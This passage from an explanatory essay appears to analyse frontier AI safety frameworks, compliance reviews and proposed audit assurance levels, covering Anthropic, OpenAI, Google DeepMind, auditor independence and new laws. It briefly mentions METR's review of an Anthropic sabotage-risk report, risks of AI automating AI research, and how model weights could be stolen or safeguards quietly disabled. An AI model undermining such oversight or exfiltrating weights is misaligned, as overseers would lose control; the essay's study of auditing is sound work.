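Anthropic dropped its clause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It also removed its pledge to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

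Under the new policy, Anthropic's promises about future safeguards still depend partly on its competitors. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards, which it could lower if other companies did not match them. It now starts from a lower level and promises more if other companies do more or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken the safeguards it already had.

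Williams and Freund, who worked on the brief, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that relying on the old clause would have tempted Anthropic to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. That temptation remains, because Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead. But when this justification plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic also considers the industry-wide risk high, it must explain how it compared itself with its competitors. A reviewer can check for the approval and the explanation much more easily than for a private judgment that the marginal risk was small.

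The new promises are also ambiguous. Anthropic will delay development in some circumstances if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, which it defines by a threshold for automating AI research. On 10 November 2026 the company disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. A reviewer would have to decide whether a "highly capable" model was imminent before working out which promises applied.

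A company with a loose policy can still act cautiously. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

OpenAI's clause is still in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The company's newer Frontier Governance Framework has no such clause, but it does not withdraw the permission, because OpenAI says in it that it will keep using and revising the older framework. The newer framework does use a better kind of baseline in one of its tests for biological and chemical weapons. That test measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's careless release cannot change the baseline.

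Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework dropped a sentence saying that the company's adoption of protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The framework still lets the company adjust security when publicly available models with similar abilities have weaker protection. Stelling and colleagues say that the earlier version had no provision for comparing risk with competitors, but the deleted sentence shows that Google DeepMind had already made its safeguards partly conditional on those of its competitors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to permit such comparisons for security when the other model is openly available. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code permits them for other safeguards.

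### What reviews could tell competitors

Neither the brief nor the compliance review paper discusses how a reviewer should treat these clauses, but they seem to allow a company to lower its safeguards and still comply. Suppose OpenAI weakened a filter, announced the change and had an analysis on file for each of its conditions. A compliance reviewer could confirm that it had taken every required step, but it would take an adequacy review to judge whether the analysis was right.

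Anthropic's current policy makes it even easier to weaken a safeguard and still comply. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep following that description or to report noteworthy changes. It should also try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. A reviewer could easily confirm that Anthropic had reported a change, but would find it much harder to judge whether Anthropic had tried hard enough to limit the risk. A useful compliance report would therefore list every safeguard the company had weakened, including those the policy allowed it to weaken.

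Homewood and colleagues expect competitors to find published reviews useful, partly because the reviews could also improve comparisons between companies. A reviewer with inside access could confirm that a company has safeguards outsiders can't see, which would make others less likely to underestimate those safeguards.

If a reviewer reported that one company had failed to install its promised safeguards, customers and regulators would learn something important. But a competitor with a clause like OpenAI's could cite the same report to justify lowering its own safeguards.

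## From voluntary reviews to frontier AI audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a broader outside check that would cover adequacy as well as compliance. Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. Homewood is the third of 48 authors. According to a notice on the first page, each author contributed to at least one section, but only Brundage necessarily endorses every claim, so the paper is poor evidence of Homewood's view on any particular point. Some of the other authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which might carry out such audits and so have a stake in the idea.

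### What an audit adds to a compliance review

An auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. If a company had promised to filter requests about biological weapons, the auditor would check that the filter was running and then assess whether it was as good as other companies' filters.

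The second question is much harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and that existing laws contain few substantive standards. They would draw on regulations, international standards and company commitments, and ask experts to fill the gaps. Until that work is done, two competent auditors could easily disagree about the same filter. The 2025 paper avoided this problem by holding each company to its own standard.

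An audit would also cover more kinds of harm. Besides deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and poor security, the paper includes harms from people's relationships with AI systems, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues find that company policies only partly cover these harms, and that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not cover them at all.

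The paper's main argument for auditing a whole company is that an auditor can be right about one system and still misjudge the company. A public chatbot might be well protected while staff use a more dangerous research model with fewer restrictions. The company might loosen a filter after the audit, or connect a harmless-looking model to tools that make it dangerous. It might also guard its public product carefully but leave the model's weights exposed, so that a thief could run the model without the filters.

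Auditors would therefore look at a company's models, including those it uses only internally, together with its computing hardware and governance. Hardware matters partly because unexplained computing use could point to an undisclosed training run. A compliance reviewer could also examine some of this, but only where the company had made promises about it in its framework.

Findings can also go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes its models and the software around them. Even the most demanding package in the 2025 paper involved only an annual review. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, looking again after major releases or incidents, and using automated monitoring for settings that change constantly. Each finding would list the conditions it depended on, such as the model version, and would lapse or lose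 status if those conditions changed.

Deciding which changes should suspend a certificate is difficult, and the paper acknowledges that there is no consensus on this. Customers would soon ignore suspensions if every adjusted setting triggered one. But if only a new model did, a company could weaken a filter and keep its certificate.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They do not measure safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

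| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a model, some internal information, interviews with key staff | Most of the company's statements about itself | Tests found no evidence that one system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some access to model internals, logs, safety cases and staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure |
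| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company conducted no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | The company complied with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

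Suppose a company says that, before release, it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons. At AAL-1, the auditor would run its own tests on the versions the company supplied. It would largely have to rely on the company's statements about how those versions were trained and whether customers use the same versions.

At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's tests, test what the model could do without its safeguards, and check that it was examining the model customers use. The auditor could discover that the company had reported only its most favourable results, but could still miss problems in systems it had not sampled or a long-running effort to hide something.

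An AAL-3 auditor could also read internal messages about safety and watch major decisions as the company made them. It would track computing use closely enough to notice a large secret training run. At AAL-4, auditors would assume the company might be trying hard to deceive them. They would inspect data centres at short notice, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who revealed undeclared computing power. Brundage and colleagues compare this level of auditing to verifying an arms control treaty, and suggest it might one day support an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

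They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already carry out audits at that level. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that this group might include, for example, any company that had, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, but the auditor would rely mainly on direct evidence and look beyond a single system. The extra cost makes most sense where a missed problem could be severe or the company has a strong incentive to cut corners. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard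 methods and better protection for trade secrets.

AAL-1 is a low bar for something called an audit, and Brundage and colleagues admit that it would not qualify as one under some standards in other fields. It supports few conclusions about the company beyond the system being examined. Outsiders would probably learn more about whether a company keeps its promises from the "more ambitious" compliance review in the 2025 paper, and more about what a particular model can do from an AAL-1 audit.

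The two highest levels are not yet feasible, mainly because an auditor would have to establish that the company had not withheld anything important. This is much harder than checking the documents the company provides. Someone could disable a safety feature with a small change or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Tracking all of a company's computing use is also technically difficult. Auditors and companies have tried secure environments that protect both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

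Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if major investment began soon. Those dates look optimistic, especially for AAL-4, which would need new ways of verifying hardware and probably government involvement. Either level could cost several million dollars a year.

### Keeping auditors independent

Most of the paper's independence rules come from established fields such as financial auditing. A lead auditor could not directly hold shares in the company being audited, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. Audit firms would avoid relying heavily on one client and would keep audits separate from consulting. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

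Some of these rules would be hard to apply in such a small field. Other industries often treat a firm's independence as threatened once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A firm specializing in frontier AI might have too few possible clients to stay below either figure. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, and former employees of private companies may struggle to sell theirs quickly.

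Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, but not lead an audit. This seems a reasonable compromise, although a lead auditor who could not follow the technical work would have to take the subcontractor's word for it. They recognise that the lead could become a "front" and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings.

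Payment is a more serious problem, since even an auditor on a fixed fee may hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards arrangements in which auditors do not depend financially on the companies they audit. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

They are also firmer about disputes than the 2025 paper. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. The company could correct factual errors and respond to draft findings, and unresolved disagreements could go to arbitration. Under the 2025 proposal, a company might act only on the findings it accepted.

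### Who would check the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to come mainly from the private sector, with public oversight. They think governments would struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. They also prefer not to concentrate too much power over AI in one institution.

They model the oversight on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. A similar non-profit for AI would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, for instance by having another auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Governments would approve its standards, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of its board seats.

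The paper also proposes an accreditation programme with a basic qualification and specialist ones in fields such as biosecurity and information security. Organisations could earn accreditation partly by employing qualified staff. Academic researchers could train as auditors, which would enlarge the pool of people without ties to AI companies. Unaccredited experts could still help with technical work.

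An oversight body with real powers would need legislation, which could take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues hope that customers, investors and insurers will press companies to accept good audits. They also want governments to require audits when buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. These pressures would be weaker for a company that sells little to businesses or governments, and weaker still for one that only uses its models internally.

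Even a powerful overseer would not guarantee good audits. The paper acknowledges that conflicts of interest have remained a problem in financial auditing since the post-Enron reforms. Auditors might also refuse the riskiest work for fear of being sued, so the paper proposes limited legal protection for those who follow good practice. It warns against protection so broad that neither the auditor nor the developer would be liable for harm.

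### What the industry has endorsed

The companies' own proposals are more cautious. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, endorsed outside assessments as a complement to internal safety work, but not a replacement for it. Its report, *Third-Party Assessments*, does not cover auditing or regulatory compliance.

The Forum sees three uses for outsiders. They can confirm a company's results by repeating tests or examining its reasoning, test a model with their own methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. Repeating a test is especially useful when a company reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous threshold. The Forum also recognises that reviewing documents may show how safeguards are meant to work but not how they work in practice.

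Brundage and colleagues largely agree with the Forum on these points, and also say that audits should complement internal safety work. The two groups mainly disagree about who controls the process. The Forum describes developers choosing when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, and it wants assessors to see only the information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen their inquiries if they find something worrying.

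The companies have some good reasons for caution. The Forum points out that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that assessors' results are hard to compare without common standards. Still, a company that controls when an assessment happens and what the assessor can access can keep the assessor away from its worst problems.

### What Anthropic and G42 have done

Anthropic and G42 had both committed to compliance reviews by 2025, but there is little public evidence that either took place. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, briefly mentions Anthropic's "RSP review with METR", in which Anthropic informally shared information about the use of its whistleblowing system. This may have been the promised compliance review, but neither Anthropic nor METR seems to have published a finding on compliance. G42 does not seem to have published one either.

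Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still requires the company to commission a review about once a year. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it does not assess adequacy. Anthropic does not promise to publish the result, so a company could keep this commitment for years without outsiders learning whether it had passed.

Anthropic has separate arrangements for outside reviews of the adequacy of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reviewer receives a version with very few redactions and has about 30 days to comment publicly on whether the reasoning is sound, whether the report contains enough information, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. The reviewer also judges whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. It must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what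 it likes, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

Anthropic must commission a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's redactions prevent outsiders from judging the overall risk. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had the power to request a review. The trust had not used that power when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

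METR has nevertheless reviewed part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures would probably have missed this disagreement.

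Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. This is a good compromise, because readers can at least tell when a redaction matters. The timing was less satisfactory, because METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it assessed and four days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2.

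The August report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of one of the report's risk assessments. Claude might catch mistakes that people miss, but it is not an independent reviewer.

### What laws and pledges require

Most of the new legal duties concern frameworks rather than audits. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It does not require an independent audit, and it mainly addresses whether developers follow their frameworks, rather than whether the frameworks are adequate.

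New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act does not require annual independent audits either.

Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, the law will require compliance reviews without addressing whether the framework is adequate.

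Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to assess, at least once a year, whether their framework is adequate and whether they are following it, but they may do this themselves. The code also calls for independent evaluators to test models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. These tests can help show whether a framework is adequate, but they are not an audit of the company.

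The broadest American pledge is the White House accord of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to both internal and external audits, and that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

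The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* covers a later meeting between the administration's AI task force and the six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Stan, the control standards and board reviews are both due in January. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, before the standards are due. If the standards are demanding and apply equally to all six companies, checking compliance with them could also reveal a good deal about adequacy, but if each company can largely write its own standards, the audits will have the same weakness as a compliance review.
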